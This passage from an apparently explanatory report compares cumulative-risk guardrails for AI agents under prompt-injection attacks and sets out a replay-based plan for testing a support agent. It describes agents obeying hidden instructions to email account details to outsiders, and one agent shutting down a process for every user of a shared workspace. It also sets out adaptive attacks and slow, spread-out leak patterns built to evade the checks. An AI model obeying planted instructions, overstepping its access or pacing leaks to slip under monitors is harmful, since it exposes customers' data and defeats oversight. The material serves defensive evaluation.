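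| Rules switched on | Cumulative? | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| + Limits on single calls | No | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + Total limits from the request | Yes | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + List of permitted tools | No | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
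| + Behavioural limits | Yes | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Attack success fell by 35.9 percentage points on the telecom tasks, and the two cumulative groups account for 2.5 of those points. On AgentDyn it fell by 52.3 points, and they account for 17.8, or about a third. Rules that judge one call at a time account for most of the drop on both.

The total limits helped in both places. They are also the easiest cumulative rules to explain to a reviewer, because they come from the task. The support agent can't take such limits from a ticket, since a stranger wrote it, but the company can set its own, such as one customer's records and three emails per ticket.

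The behavioural limits are closer to a general risk score, and they had mixed results. They left attack success unchanged on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they cut it from 5.9% to 1.4%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. The 57.3% figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Completion without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, a difference of only about four tasks.

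These limits work when an attack creates extra activity. Du and colleagues compared runs of the same AgentDyn requests with and without attacks, and the attacked runs had more tool calls, writes and tokens. An attack that replaces ordinary steps instead of adding to them would raise these counts less.

The order of the steps affects how much credit each group gets. If a recipient rule and an email limit would both stop the same attack, the recipient rule gets all the credit because it came first. Du and colleagues did not report a run with only the cumulative rules, so their results show only how much those rules help when added to others.

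RATION also uses no data labels, so reading a public help page and reading a customer's bank details each count as one call. These results therefore support limits on activity, but they don't show whether adding points for sensitive data would improve those limits.

Du and colleagues then used the telecom tasks to try three kinds of attack aimed at RATION itself. Two of them succeeded more often than the standard attacks, which succeeded 6.4% of the time.

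| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION with one extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Automated, first method | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Automated, second method | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

A company that tests only with a standard collection of attacks may therefore underestimate the risk from someone who has studied its guardrail.

### A risk window that mostly saves money

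*FinHarness* was tested on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases from a finance benchmark. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. Successful attacks fell from 41 (38.3%) to 16 (15.0%). The number of legitimate cases approved hardly changed, falling from 44 (41.1%) to 42 (39.3%).

The small drop in approvals is only somewhat reassuring, because the agent failed to approve 63 of the 107 legitimate cases even without the guardrail. The guardrail could therefore do visible harm only in the other 44. With a support agent that already answers nearly every ticket, it could disrupt a much larger share of cases.

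The most useful comparison is with simpler ways of checking each step.

| Check | Attack success | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper judge at every step | 26.2% | 35.5% |
| Stronger judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| *FinHarness*, window chooses the judge | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| *FinHarness*, stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |

The difference between 17.8% and 15.0% is three cases and could easily be chance. The last two rows differ only in whether the running total of recent risk decides which judge to use. Ignoring the total and always using the stronger judge nearly halved attack success, but took 646 calls to that judge instead of 138. The running total therefore reduces the amount of checking, and the rest of the improvement comes from the judges and the warnings the system gives the agent.

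A test log should record whether each hold came before the call ran, because a late verdict cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email. A variant that judged each call after it had run approved 46.7% of legitimate cases and let 19.6% of attacks succeed. Subtracting the second rate from the first makes this variant look better than the version that checks beforehand, even though it judges calls too late to stop them.

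In a larger set of 856 attacks, the average hid weaknesses. Compared with using the cheaper judge at every step, *FinHarness* cut the success rate of forged-document attacks from 32.1% to 7.1%, but the rate for direct injections rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The 24 direct injections came from three templates replayed in eight scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. The result is still a reason to report each attack type separately.

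### A shared budget for rare, severe outcomes

Pan and colleagues come closest to a cumulative points score, because every step draws on one budget. Their method gives more attention to rare, costly outcomes than to the average one:

1. The software adds up the cost of the steps so far, C, and subtracts it from a budget, B, which is 20 in the main tests.
2. For the next action, it samples 200 possible outputs and gives each a cost.
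3. It takes the 11 most expensive samples and calculates a weighted average, with slightly more weight on the worst.
4. If the average is below B − C, the action runs. If it equals B − C, the action runs and the workflow then stops. If it is higher, the software rejects the action and asks for another, and after several failures it ends the task with a safe reply.

The method scores an action that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous as if the disaster will happen. The sampling takes a lot of computation, and the whole method uses 2.34 times as much as an undefended agent.

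On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 47.5% to 3.9% and task completion rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. With the newer GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, while task completion stayed at about 76%.

Pan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 36.7%, with 3.9% of risky cases missed. For all seven methods in their comparison, the false-positive rate is exactly 100% minus the completion rate, so it seems to count every task that failed for any reason. Even the agent without a defence has a "false-positive rate" of 43.3%, although it has no check that could flag anything. A company therefore cannot use this figure to predict false holds. The earlier estimate of 740 wrongly flagged tickets a day has no sound basis, because it applied this rate to all of the support company's ordinary tickets.

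The evidence for the shared budget is also weaker than it appears. Removing it caused the largest loss of safety in most of the tests, but with Llama 3 70B, attack success returned to exactly the undefended rates of 87.75% for direct attacks and 45.50% for indirect ones, so this compared a working guardrail with none. Replacing the shared budget with a separate limit for each step would have shown what the running total adds.

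The point values raise a similar doubt. Before the language model adjusts the figure, an email to an outside address adds about 39 points, nearly twice the whole budget. Unless the model lowers that figure substantially, the method would reject the email even as the agent's first action, which a per-action rule could also do.

Removing the weights reportedly raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The weights on the 11 samples differ by only about 5% from the mildest to the worst, so an ordinary average should give nearly the same result.

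### Replaying the support agent's past sessions

The support company can get more relevant numbers from its own tickets. A replay feeds recorded tool calls through the check without sending anything, so it can try many thresholds in minutes:

1. Set aside about 1,000 past tickets that played no part in choosing the points or the threshold.
2. Look for real attacks among them and move those to a separate set.
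3. Replace the customers with invented ones, and add planted leaks to copies of the tickets.
4. Run every session through each combination of rules.
5. For each threshold, record the false holds, the approvals and the number of records lost.
6. Let the live agent work through a smaller sample in a test environment, where it can respond to holds.

Separating the cases used to set the limits from those used to test them, as in the first step, prevents inflated results. Pan and colleagues chose their budget of 20 after trying several values under direct attacks, and their main results include direct attacks too. Du and colleagues instead tested each request with limits they had built from other requests.

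#### Checking that ordinary sessions are ordinary

A label of "harmless" is not enough for the second step. *FinHarness* describes a finance collection in which 16 of 26 supposedly legitimate cases contained hidden instructions. In four of them, the unprotected agent emailed real account or payee details from the test to an outsider. Every step scored 0.04 or less because the tools were missing from the points table, so five steps came to at most 0.20, far below the limit of 1.0. With the system in place, the language-model judge and the agent's own refusal, not the running total, prevented all four leaks.

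In an internal trial of its detection system, the data company Snowflake had three models independently review every session, including those the system had passed as safe. People then reviewed the sessions on which the models disagreed. The support company could do the same, since its staff would need days to read 1,000 full transcripts.

The sample also needs unusual but authorised work. In about 6,000 sessions by security testers, Snowflake's system found possible risks for every participant but raised no alerts once it accounted for their permissions. In about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineering staff, it flagged three people, and one case turned out to be an agent that had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. These are the vendor's own figures, and its system reviews whole sessions instead of adding up points. For the support agent, unusual but authorised work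 might be a monthly correction of many customers' addresses.

#### Planting leaks at several speeds

The planted leaks should include one large request, a steady series of small ones, a series with harmless searches in between, and a series that leaks one record per ticket. Some should be spread over hours to test any risk points that expire. Others should send data to a permitted destination, such as the courier's website, because a list of permitted destinations will block leaks to anywhere else.

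Suppose 1,000 clean tickets each involve one customer record and one email. Of these tickets, 800 need more than two searches, 80 need more than seven, 15 need more than 12 and three need more than 17. At the original point values, with a separate total for each ticket, the replay gives these results for an attacker trying to take forty records by web request:

| Threshold | False holds per 1,000 tickets | Lost in one request | Lost one at a time | Lost at one per ticket |
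|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 800 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 25 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The company can plot false holds on one axis and leaked records on the other, with a line for each kind of leak. Raising the threshold from 20 to 25 lets at most one more record leak per ticket. At 2,000 tickets a day, it cuts false holds from 160 to 30, which saves more than four hours of review.

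The plot also shows when changing the threshold alone is not enough. Removing the points for public searches and using a threshold of 15 would cause no false holds on these tickets and lose one record per ticket, which is better than any row in the table. The leak of one record per ticket stays at forty at every threshold, so stopping it requires a rule on destinations.

#### Comparing rules on the same sessions

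The company should test all eight combinations of its per-action rules, its label-flow rules and the score, including none of them, so that the benefit it measures for each doesn't depend on the order in which they were added. The most important comparison is between the two sets of fixed rules alone and the same rules with the score, because it shows what the company gains from the reviewers' extra time.

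Every combination is tested on the same leaks, so only the leaks that one combination stops and another misses help show which of the two is better. Suppose the score stops nine leaks that the label-flow rule misses, and the label-flow rule stops one that the score misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that the ten leaks are independent, so ten copies of one hidden instruction with different customer names would not be enough.

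Even if the guardrail stops all of 30 independent leaks, its true miss rate could be almost 10%. Getting that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 leaks with no misses. The live sample should therefore include new attacks each time, written by someone who knows the point table and tries to get as many invented records as possible past the check.
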